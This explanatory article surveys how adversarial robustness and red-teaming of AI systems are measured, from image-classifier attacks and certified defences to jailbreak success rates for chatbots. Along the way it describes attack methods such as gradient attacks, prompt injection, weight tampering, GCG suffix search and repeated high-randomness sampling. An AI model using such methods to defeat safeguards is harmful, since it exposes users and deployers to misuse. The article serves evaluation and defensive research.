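# Adversarial robustness metrics and red-teaming protocols for AI evaluation

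## Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and the parts of a test

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone is deliberately trying to make it fail. In red-teaming, people or programs take the attacker's role and look for failures before a real attacker does. Both ideas are older than chatbots. Security researchers were getting junk mail past machine-learning spam filters in 2004. Governments now write adversarial testing into rules for AI. Such rules need tests whose results mean the same thing in different laboratories, which most red-teamers have never tried to produce.

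### Average performance and performance under attack

Developers usually test an AI system on a sample of ordinary inputs and report the share it gets right. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes this average-case performance from robustness, which concerns the worst case. A system can do very well on average and very badly in the worst case, and an attacker does not pick inputs at random. If a system errs on one input in a million, ordinary users will hardly ever meet the error, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time.

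KataGo was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go in 2022, and far better than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. It wins by leading KataGo into a blunder that a person would foresee, and human experts who studied the method could use it to beat several superhuman programs. An earlier version of the attack got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers blocked this with a hard-coded rule and trained a new attacker against the patched program, and that attacker found the blunder described above.

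Even a result like this shows only that KataGo is at least this easy to exploit. A better attacker might achieve more with fewer resources, and nobody can compute the true worst case for a game with about 10^172 possible positions. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that if a model has any probability of producing an unwanted output, some prompt exists that will bring it out. It is therefore better to test how much effort an attack takes than whether a system is perfectly robust. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a 2024 follow-up on KataGo, takes this approach by aiming for a program that makes no mistakes humans could easily correct and that attackers trained with little computing power cannot reliably defeat.

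Attacks on AI systems fall into a handful of kinds. An adversarial example is an ordinary input that an attacker has modified so that the model misreads it, such as a stop sign marked so that a car's vision system sees a speed limit. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. (In NIST's taxonomy, this is "indirect" prompt injection, and prompt injection also includes instructions that a user types in to override those of the application's designer.) In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data, sometimes so that a chosen phrase will later trigger a chosen behaviour. Tampering with model weights means changing the numbers that training produced, for instance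 by briefly retraining a downloadable model until it stops refusing requests.

### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red-teaming" comes from the military. In the early nineteenth century, Prussian officers played a tabletop war game with blue pieces for their own forces and red for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. By the 1980s, the National Security Agency had red teams testing the security of classified computer systems, and companies later hired similar groups to break into their own networks.

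*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed borrowing red-teaming for AI, and Microsoft set up an AI red team the same year. The team at first looked mainly for conventional security holes and altered inputs. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held until then, and a US presidential order had mentioned red-teaming eight times. By then the term covered much more than breaking into systems. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that it increasingly meant provoking a model into undesired or incorrect responses.

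Researchers disagree about how much of computer-security red-teaming carries over to AI. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of it, and argues that testers who know only the AI part will miss weaknesses in the ordinary software around a model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) supports this view with an example from Microsoft's work, a video-processing application that attackers could have entered through an outdated software component without fooling the AI. Unlike most conventional software flaws, however, a weakness in a language model may not be reproducible. The model picks its words partly by chance, so a prompt that worked once may fail a minute later, and finding that an attack can work doesn't show how often it does.

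### Finding failures and counting them

Red-teaming has two uses, and the first is discovery. A tester tries whatever seems promising and reports what broke. In one Microsoft operation, the team found that a model that reads text and images usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the instruction was inside an image. Such a finding helps the people who have to fix the model. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a single harmful output doesn't show how likely the same prompt is to work again, why it worked or, in some cases, whether the output counts as harm.

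The number of failures found is a poor measure of a model's safety because it depends on who was looking, where they looked and for how long. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six public exercises and found that testers working against the clock sometimes kept returning to the same type of harm because it was easy to produce, while harder ones may have gone untested. If a team reports 200 failures in one model and 50 in another, the second model may be safer, or its testers may have worked more slowly or looked for harder failures. Finding no failures is no better as evidence of safety. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, concluded after a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 that red-teaming can prove a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

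The other use, measurement, estimates how often a failure occurs once testers know how to recognise it. The same Microsoft team did this when it checked an image generator for gender bias. It wrote prompts that did not specify the sex of the people in the scene, sent each one 50 times, and labelled the pictures by hand. This produces a proportion based on a known number of trials, and another team can repeat the exercise on another model.

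Only this second kind of result can be compared across systems, and only under two conditions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains them with a medical example. Nobody would judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate, however many patients took part, because the two rates describe different things. Comparing red-teaming results likewise requires figures that describe the same thing and a procedure that actually measures it, and a larger sample can't make up for the lack of either.

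Measurement covers only harms that someone has already thought of. When a model gains a new ability, such as holding a persuasive spoken conversation, no existing set of test prompts covers what a scammer might do with it. Failures have to be discovered before later tests can count them. A regulator has reason to want both discovery and measurement, but can compare only a measured failure rate with a limit.

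### Resistance to attack and dangerous capability

A resistance test measures whether an attacker can get past a system's safeguards, meaning any measures meant to stop misuse, such as trained refusals or filters on inputs and outputs. A capability test measures what the model could do for someone if there were no safeguards. For example, a model may have expert knowledge of biological weapons but refuse every request for help making one. It would do well on resistance, but its capability would be alarming. A model that complied with these requests but produced nonsense would do poorly on resistance and show little dangerous capability.

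The two tests also distort each other's results. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that large models can often read requests written in an encoding that small models do not understand. An attack in that encoding will fail against the small model, and a careless tester will record the failure as robustness. CSET suggests running the same exercise on a guarded and an unguarded version of the model. If neither version gives useful help, the exercise provides no evidence that the safeguards work, but if only the unguarded version does, the safeguards account for the difference.

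CSET reports that many people use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. The US executive order of October 2023 defined AI red-teaming as structured testing for "flaws and vulnerabilities", including harmful outputs, limitations and risks of misuse, which covers both kinds of test. This ambiguity matters when the law requires testing, because a developer could meet a loosely worded requirement by showing that its model knows little about weapons, without testing its safeguards. The next model, trained on more data, might know much more about weapons and rely on the same untested safeguards.

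### Seven things a complete test specifies

Chouldechova and colleagues describe what a measured attack rate depends on, and Feffer and colleagues list questions to settle before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. Together, their work gives seven items that a test must specify before its result can serve as a standard.

1. The threat model: who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what access they have. Someone typing into a public chatbot and someone holding a copy of the model's weights are different attackers, and a system may resist one and not the other. Researchers speak of white-box attacks when the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box when they know little or nothing of its workings, and gray-box for the range between. The threat model also settles whether the attacker knows the defence and may change tactics in response to it.

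2. The system version and settings: which release of the model, with what standing instructions, which filters around it, and how much randomness in its answers. A bare model and the product built on it can give quite different results. Since developers keep changing both, a result belongs to one configuration on one date.

3. The attack goals: the particular things the attackers try to make the system do. Poorly chosen goals can spoil everything downstream. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used as examples of political activity forbidden by OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category as evidence of weak safeguards.

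4. The attack budget: how many attempts, how much time, computing power or money. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Feffer and colleagues add the question of whether the testers' resources resemble those of the attacker they stand in for.

5. The judge: the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Microsoft's team found that language models do this well enough for hate speech but less reliably for medicine or cybersecurity, where it turned to human specialists. Overall accuracy is not enough to vouch for a judge. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the reported success rates come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different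 kinds of mistake on each.

6. The metric: the number that the test reports, with the rule for computing it. The usual choice is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that the judge counted as achieved. There are others, such as the hours an expert needs to break a safeguard. CSET has floated a measure of how far testers must reword a prompt to defeat one version of a model's safeguards compared with another.

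7. The pass mark: the value that a system must reach before its maker may sell it or put it into use. No experiment can supply this. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of tolerable risk, on the ground that it depends too much on the application, so the choice falls to whoever has authority over that application.

The items depend on one another, and the pass mark depends on the others most. Suppose a rule allows attackers to achieve no more than 5% of their goals, and each attempt on a goal has the same 1% chance of success. The expected success rate is 4.9% with five attempts per goal, so the system passes, but 5.9% with six, so the same system fails. A rule that doesn't specify the budget therefore lets whoever runs the test decide the outcome.

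### Law, standard and voluntary framework

Three kinds of document can specify these items: binding laws, technical standards and voluntary frameworks. They differ in what happens to someone who ignores them. A binding law creates duties that an authority can enforce, typically with fines or by keeping a product off the market. Legislators usually write these duties in general terms and leave the method to others. Technical standards tend to supply the method. They are detailed specifications, usually drafted by committees of engineers, companies and public bodies, and nobody has to follow one unless a law or contract requires it. A law can also reward those who do. In the European Union, a company that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law once the Official Journal has cited that standard. A voluntary framework is organised advice with no penalty for ignoring it,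 although a customer can write it into a contract and a later law can adopt its vocabulary. NIST's taxonomy of attacks is a voluntary framework, and its opening pages state that it establishes no legal requirement and has no force of law.

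## Image classifiers: robust accuracy and certified robustness

Image classifiers were the first AI systems to get a standard robustness metric. A classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list, so a line of code can check whether an attack succeeded by comparing two labels. Designing strong attacks was harder. For years, researchers published robustness scores that others then halved, or cut to zero, by attacking the same system more competently.

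### Robust accuracy

Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 images for testing. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An attacker adds a change δ to these numbers. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under the worst change of size at most ε:

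robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) × Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

Here n is the number of test images, yᵢ is the true label of image xᵢ, and f gives the classifier's label. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they don't. Because the formula takes the minimum, an image counts as an error if even one change within the limit makes the classifier mislabel it. At ε = 0 the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

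The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. If an attacker alters 100 of the numbers by 0.1 each, the change has size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 1 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1. The usual CIFAR-10 test assumes a white-box attacker and uses the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The altered picture looks much the same to a person.

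Testers search for the worst change rather than trying every candidate, because 17 possible settings for each of 3,072 numbers give about 10^3,780 candidates. Someone who has the weights can calculate the gradient, which shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it makes the right label less likely. The most popular attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a small step in those directions, pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its original value, and repeats.

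As with KataGo, a better search might succeed where a given attack fails, so robust accuracy measured with that attack is only an upper bound on the true value.

### How defences scored well and then fell

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose developers argued that they would withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples, so PGD failed to find the examples and the defences looked strong. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, each under the threat model its developers had chosen.

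One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. The row changes in jumps, which leaves no gradient for an attack to follow. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, and measured 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues left the model unchanged but treated the encoding as smooth when they calculated the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Accuracy fell from 46% to 9% for PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up each picture before classifying it. Another defence resized and padded pictures at random. Its developers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but an attack that averaged over those choices reduced accuracy from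 32.8% to zero.

Adversarial training was one of the two defences that held up. The same study also listed warning signs of an obfuscated gradient. For example, an attack that can change the picture without limit should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack is at fault. Some obfuscated gradients show none of these signs, so a clean result on the checklist does not prove that a defence is sound, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Other researchers had begun to treat it as proof.

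### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Some inflated robustness scores had more mundane causes. The tester must choose a step size for PGD, and a poor choice makes the defence look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes another cause. If a developer multiplies a classifier's output scores by a large constant, every image keeps its label, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before. But the gradient can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD then fails to find adversarial examples.

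AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to adjust. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when the model's outputs are rescaled. FAB searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted label. Square Attack uses random changes and the model's output scores, without gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. The variety matters because a single attack can overstate a model's robustness. On one defended model, one of the PGD versions left 89.48% of images correctly classified when run alone, while the other left none.

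Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had published for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13. They recommended it as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, therefore lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that any reliable attack has produced. The table follows five CIFAR-10 defences through these stages.

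| Defence | Developers' figure | AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein | Best known, from RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2018) | 47.04% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial interpolation training (2019) | 68.7% | 36.45% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training (2019) | 58.6% | 29.35% | 29.35% |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 52.4% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Restricting the hidden space (2019) | 32.32% | 0.28% | 0.28% |

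Plain adversarial training ranks fourth of these five defences by the developers' figures, but first by a clear margin when all five are tested against the same attacks.

The leaderboard's maintainers started it because they had counted more than 3,000 papers on the subject and it was still unclear which approaches worked. In the terms of the previous section, the test fixes the threat model, attack goals, budget, judge and metric, but it sets no pass mark. Each entry identifies one model.

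The best CIFAR-10 score under attack is 73.71%, by a large network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 with 300 million synthetic images. It labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. An ordinary undefended network labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but 0% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranked the Bartoldson model first. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best score is 42.66%. For ImageNet, a set of much larger photographs in a thousand classes, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best AutoAttack score of 62.12% at the smaller limit of 4/255. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, but researchers still use the test. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) evaluates its training method with AutoAttack at 8/255.

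That ImageNet record warrants some caution. It belongs to MeanSparse, an add-on that smooths out small variations inside an already robust network. When its developers added it to the Bartoldson model, the AutoAttack score rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the add-on, then lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without it. RobustBench lists the same reversal for a second CIFAR-10 model and for one on CIFAR-100. In all three cases, the gain held only against a fixed set of attacks. The leaderboard's founding paper, *RobustBench*, anticipated this problem and invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. Such attacks have since broken many defences for language models too.

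Small departures from the protocol also change the scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and left out FAB, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, which would be enough to change several places in the ranking.

Robust models are less accurate on ordinary images, which papers on defences seldom make clear. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with undefended ones. Where figures existed for exactly the same network design, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and norm. A company that uses a robust model gets this lower accuracy even if its system is rarely attacked.

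### Certificates from random noise

An attack can show that a harmful change exists. Certification is a proof that none exists within some distance of an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, made this practical for large networks. Their method, randomised smoothing, turns any classifier into a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
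2. Have the classifier label each noisy copy, and take the label with the most votes as the answer.
3. From the votes, work out a share p that the winning label would almost certainly reach over endlessly many copies.
4. If p is above one half, the certified radius is R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of the distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64, so no change with an ℓ2 size below 0.64 can alter the answer. With the same σ, p = 0.99 would give a radius of 1.16, and p = 0.6 only 0.13.

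The formula comes from calculating how much a change to the image could reduce the winning class's share of the vote. Adding δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winning share falls most when the classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. In that case, the share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a change of size 0.3 could cut the vote from 90% to about 75% at worst, and a change of 0.64 could cut it to half, eliminating the majority. The proof assumes nothing about the underlying classifier, and no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

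In practice, testers estimate p from a sample, so they use a conservative value. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies are labeled "cat", a tester who wants 99.9% confidence can conclude only that the true share is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. Using more copies narrows the difference but takes more computing.

The guarantee holds against every attacker who stays within the radius, including those using methods that nobody has invented yet. It applies only to the vote on that one image, not to the original classifier. The certified label can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, which *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) defines as the share of test images that get the correct label with a certified radius greater than a chosen r. The radius also doesn't carry over to other norms. Changing all 3,072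 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, far outside a radius of 0.64, so this certificate doesn't cover the leaderboard's attacker.

Smoothing lowers accuracy sharply. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier that did best at radius 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly. For the classifier that did best at radius 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%. These radii are modest, since a change of size 1.0 is enough to alter a single pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote share, but it also obscures the details needed for classification. Current systems recover some of the lost accuracy by cleaning each noisy copy with an image-generating diffusion model before classifying it, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does.

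Smoothing also takes a lot of computing time. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a competing method with absolute guarantees, estimates that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image. It adds that smoothing wrongly certifies up to about 0.1% of cases, which it considers unacceptable where security is critical. That standard is severe, given that a score from attacks has no limit on its error. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computing time by replacing much of the sampling with calculation, and certifies images nearly ten times faster.

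Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy for the same norm and limit, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. RobustBench includes a rare example with both bounds, a small five-layer network designed to be verified by software using a method other than smoothing. Its provable robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.4 percentage points. However, the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The leaderboard's top model is far more useful, but no such proof supports its robust accuracy of 73.71%, and a better attack could still lower that figure.

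### Small pixel changes and real attackers

The main objection to this work is that real attackers have no reason to keep each colour value within 8/255 of the original. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by far more than the ℓ∞ limit allows. Others rotate, crop or compress the picture, and a classifier could top the leaderboard yet fail against all of these attacks.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) makes this objection in a synthesis of nine sources on robustness testing, most of them peer-reviewed papers. It concludes that published scores are systematically inflated because testers' attacks are too weak and their threat models too narrow. On weak attacks, it cites work showing that defences which clean up images with diffusion models collapse once the attacker computes gradients correctly, and mentions a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.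 On narrow threat models, one of the nine sources tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths and found that accuracy under the worst of them was lower than random guessing.

Talluri also built a testing tool, Auto-ART, which checks for obfuscated gradients before it runs attacks in several norms. On ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, robust accuracy averaged over the norms was 12.3 points below the ℓ∞ score, and accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. (The abstract wrongly gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst, which is 11.2.) ℓ1 changes reduced accuracy the most. A drop is believable because these models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, but its size is much less certain. It depends on how large an ℓ1 change the tester allows, and no ℓ1 limit is equivalent to a given ℓ∞ limit. Some of the model names also don't match the scores that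 the leaderboard lists for them. The tool's 92% success rate at detecting obfuscated gradients is even weaker evidence, because Talluri set the detection threshold using the same 12 cases that produced the figure.

Defenders of the pixel test reply that a precise threat model, even an artificial one, made progress measurable. Athalye and colleagues urged developers to make testable claims, such as 90% accuracy within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 against an attacker with full access. The seven defences they broke had made claims of this kind, so a few experiments could refute them, whereas a claim to resist "realistic manipulation" would have been too vague to refute. Under the same limit of 8/255, the best known robust accuracy has since risen from 44.04% for the adversarially trained model of 2018 to 73.71% for the best model of 2024, and researchers have attacked both models hard enough to make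 the improvement credible.

The reply is convincing about research but doesn't make robust accuracy a measure of safety in use. Measuring safety in use requires deciding which changes an attacker could actually make to the system in question. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists test procedures for neural networks and image recognition, including ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 and IEEE 3129-2023. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but, as Talluri notes, prescribes no protocol. A regulator who adopted the 8/255 limit for driver-assistance cameras would get comparable results, but they would not cover attacks like the sticker on the stop sign.

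## Chatbots: what an attack success rate measures

An attacker can type anything to a chatbot, with no equivalent of the 8/255 limit used for image classifiers. There is also no label to check the reply against, so someone has to read it and decide whether it was harmful. Researchers still summarise the results as one number, the attack success rate, and rank models, defences and jailbreaks by it, as US government testers have done with American and Chinese models. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these rankings are unfounded because researchers treat the rates as measurements without saying what they measure.

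### What the rate estimates

Suppose a new jailbreak gets harmful answers to 65 of 100 test requests and an older one gets 40. This describes what happened with those requests on one model. The claim that the new jailbreak is better also covers requests that nobody has tried, so the two rates are only estimates of something more general. Defining that something takes three ingredients:

- a distribution of goals D, meaning the range of harmful requests that matter and how much weight each has;
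- attack conditions C, meaning what the attacker knows and may do, including the number of attempts;
- a success criterion s, which equals 1 if a response counts as harmful given the request and 0 if it doesn't.

For a system L, the true probability of success is then

α = Pr[s(L(τ(x)), x) = 1], with x drawn from D

Here x is a harmful request, τ(x) is the version that the attacker sends under conditions C, and L(τ(x)) is the system's response. Nobody can observe α directly. A tester picks n requests, uses a judge J in place of s, and calculates

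attack success rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ J(L(τ(xᵢ)), xᵢ)

Because the rate counts goals rather than attacks, a request that a tester tries fifty times still counts once.

Comparing attack success rates requires conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying probabilities α are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each rate is a sound estimate of its own α. Validity requires suitable test requests and a judge that agrees with the success criterion. The criterion must also be relevant to safety. If a tester defined a harmful response as any response containing the word "hibiscus", the rate could be measured perfectly and still be unrelated to safety.

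### One response against the best of 392

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported a success rate of 0.89 for their new method, generation exploitation, and 0.31 for an established one, GCG. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The researchers ran the search for 500 steps and then drew one response. Generation exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The researchers drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring program chose the most promising response for the judge to assess.

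These are different quantities. The GCG figure estimates how often one response succeeds, while the other estimates, more or less, how often at least one of 392 does. If each response to a request has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K responses is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this gives the 98% mentioned earlier. A request that the model answers once in a hundred tries is therefore almost certain to count as a successful attack when any of 392 tries can succeed, but very unlikely to when only one try is allowed. Generation exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't conclude that from its score of 0.89 against GCG's 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would let GCG try 392 of the strings it produced during its search and count any success.

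They also reran the experiment to find out whether the settings mattered at all. On the 13B model, about 20% of single responses succeeded at almost every setting. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries, however, rose steeply as the researchers increased the randomness. An invented example shows how both can be true. If 20 requests in 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, the rate is 20% for one try and 20% for 49. If every request succeeds a fifth of the time, the rate for one try is still 20%, but for 49 tries it is over 99.9%. More randomness pushes a model from the first pattern towards the second, because some requests that never worked begin to work occasionally. (On the smaller 7B chat model, the single-response rate did rise noticeably as well.)

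Repeating a plain request many times can work almost as well as the best jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, giving each jailbreak about 50 tries per request but the unaltered request only one. The best jailbreak scored 88% on Llama 2 7B Chat, and most scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues put the same 160 unaltered requests to that model 50 times each, at high randomness, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The two groups used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, researchers who credit a jailbreak's design for its score should first show that it beats asking the same thing 50 times.

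*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives two standard definitions of the attack success rate, one that averages over N attempts and one that counts a goal as achieved if any of the N succeeds. The label "Top-1" is also ambiguous. In some papers it means that any one of several attacks worked on a given request, and in others it means the score of the single best attack across all requests. The rate also tends to be higher if the attacker tuned the jailbreak on the same requests used in the final test.

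The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, reports the chance of a break within one attempt. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in tests of requests for help with chemical weapons. Readers can easily underrate such figures because attackers can try repeatedly. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker making 50 attempts would have about a 51% chance of at least one success against the first model and 95% against the second. The real figures are probably lower, since some requests will fail however often the attacker repeats them, but the per-attempt rate doesn't show by how much. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports expert hours instead of a per-attempt rate.

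### Harmful requests that aren't harmful

Chu and colleagues' plain requests succeeded surprisingly often on the first try, from 31% of the time on the most resistant model to 52% on the least resistant. In a few categories, such as adult content, some rates reached 80% to 94%. Either the models were very unsafe or something was wrong with the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that the adult-content category included one for tips on using adult dating apps and another about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these does not violate any provider's rules under any reasonable reading.

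The political category had the same problem, since only one of its ten prompts clearly violated the policy. Several prompts asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden but didn't ask it to. When one prompt asked for persuasive scripts for calling constituents, Meta's Llama 3 produced a bland template with blanks for the candidate's name and office. It refused the one prompt that clearly sought forbidden help, which was about targeting undecided voters. A model could therefore get a terrible score in this category while behaving correctly on the only prompt that tested the policy.

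Attack success rates are also hard to compare between categories, because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. If a model's rate is higher for adult content than for hate speech, the test may simply have used more effective requests for adult content. The comparison would make sense if testers sampled each category from what real users type, since the two rates would then measure how often the model fails in practice.

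### What judge errors do to the score

Human reading is slow, so most researchers use a program as the judge. This may be a classifier trained for the purpose or an ordinary chat model with grading instructions. Two numbers describe its errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, for one response per request,

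reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The earlier example of two equally vulnerable systems follows from this formula. The table gives the error rates that produce its figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reported rate | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

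The judge misses more successes on system A and raises more false alarms on system B, and the two kinds of error balance in the accuracy figure. Someone who knows both error rates for a system can undo the damage by rearranging the formula:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50. Using system A's error rates on system B would give 0.73, so the correction needs separate error rates for each system.

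In practice, judges' errors can depend on the model being tested. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In the same work, a rule-based judge put one jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Errors can also depend on the attack. Some jailbreaks add nonsense text that makes the model ramble, which common judges tend to count as success.

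Judges disagree partly because researchers define success differently. *JailMeter* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model understood the malicious request and answered it completely, while *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also counts partial successes. On JailMeter's dataset, a judge called JailbreakRadar identified 98.63% of the successful attacks, but only 29.09% of the attacks it flagged were real successes, so it would report about 3.4 times the true success rate. StrongREJECT's judge identified 25.71% of the successes. Because JailMeter is a rival judging method tested on its own dataset, its ranking of the judges is weaker evidence than the size of the disagreement between them.

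Repeated sampling makes false positives much worse. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. If the judge's errors are independent and each request is sampled 392 times, the judge will flag at least one answer for 98% of requests, giving a perfectly safe model a 98% attack success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected several attacks' rates by multiplying each by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate, which relies on drawing many samples, fell to last place. A ranking that changes this much is not a sound basis for choosing a defence, although the correction can overshoot because it leaves out successes that the judge missed.

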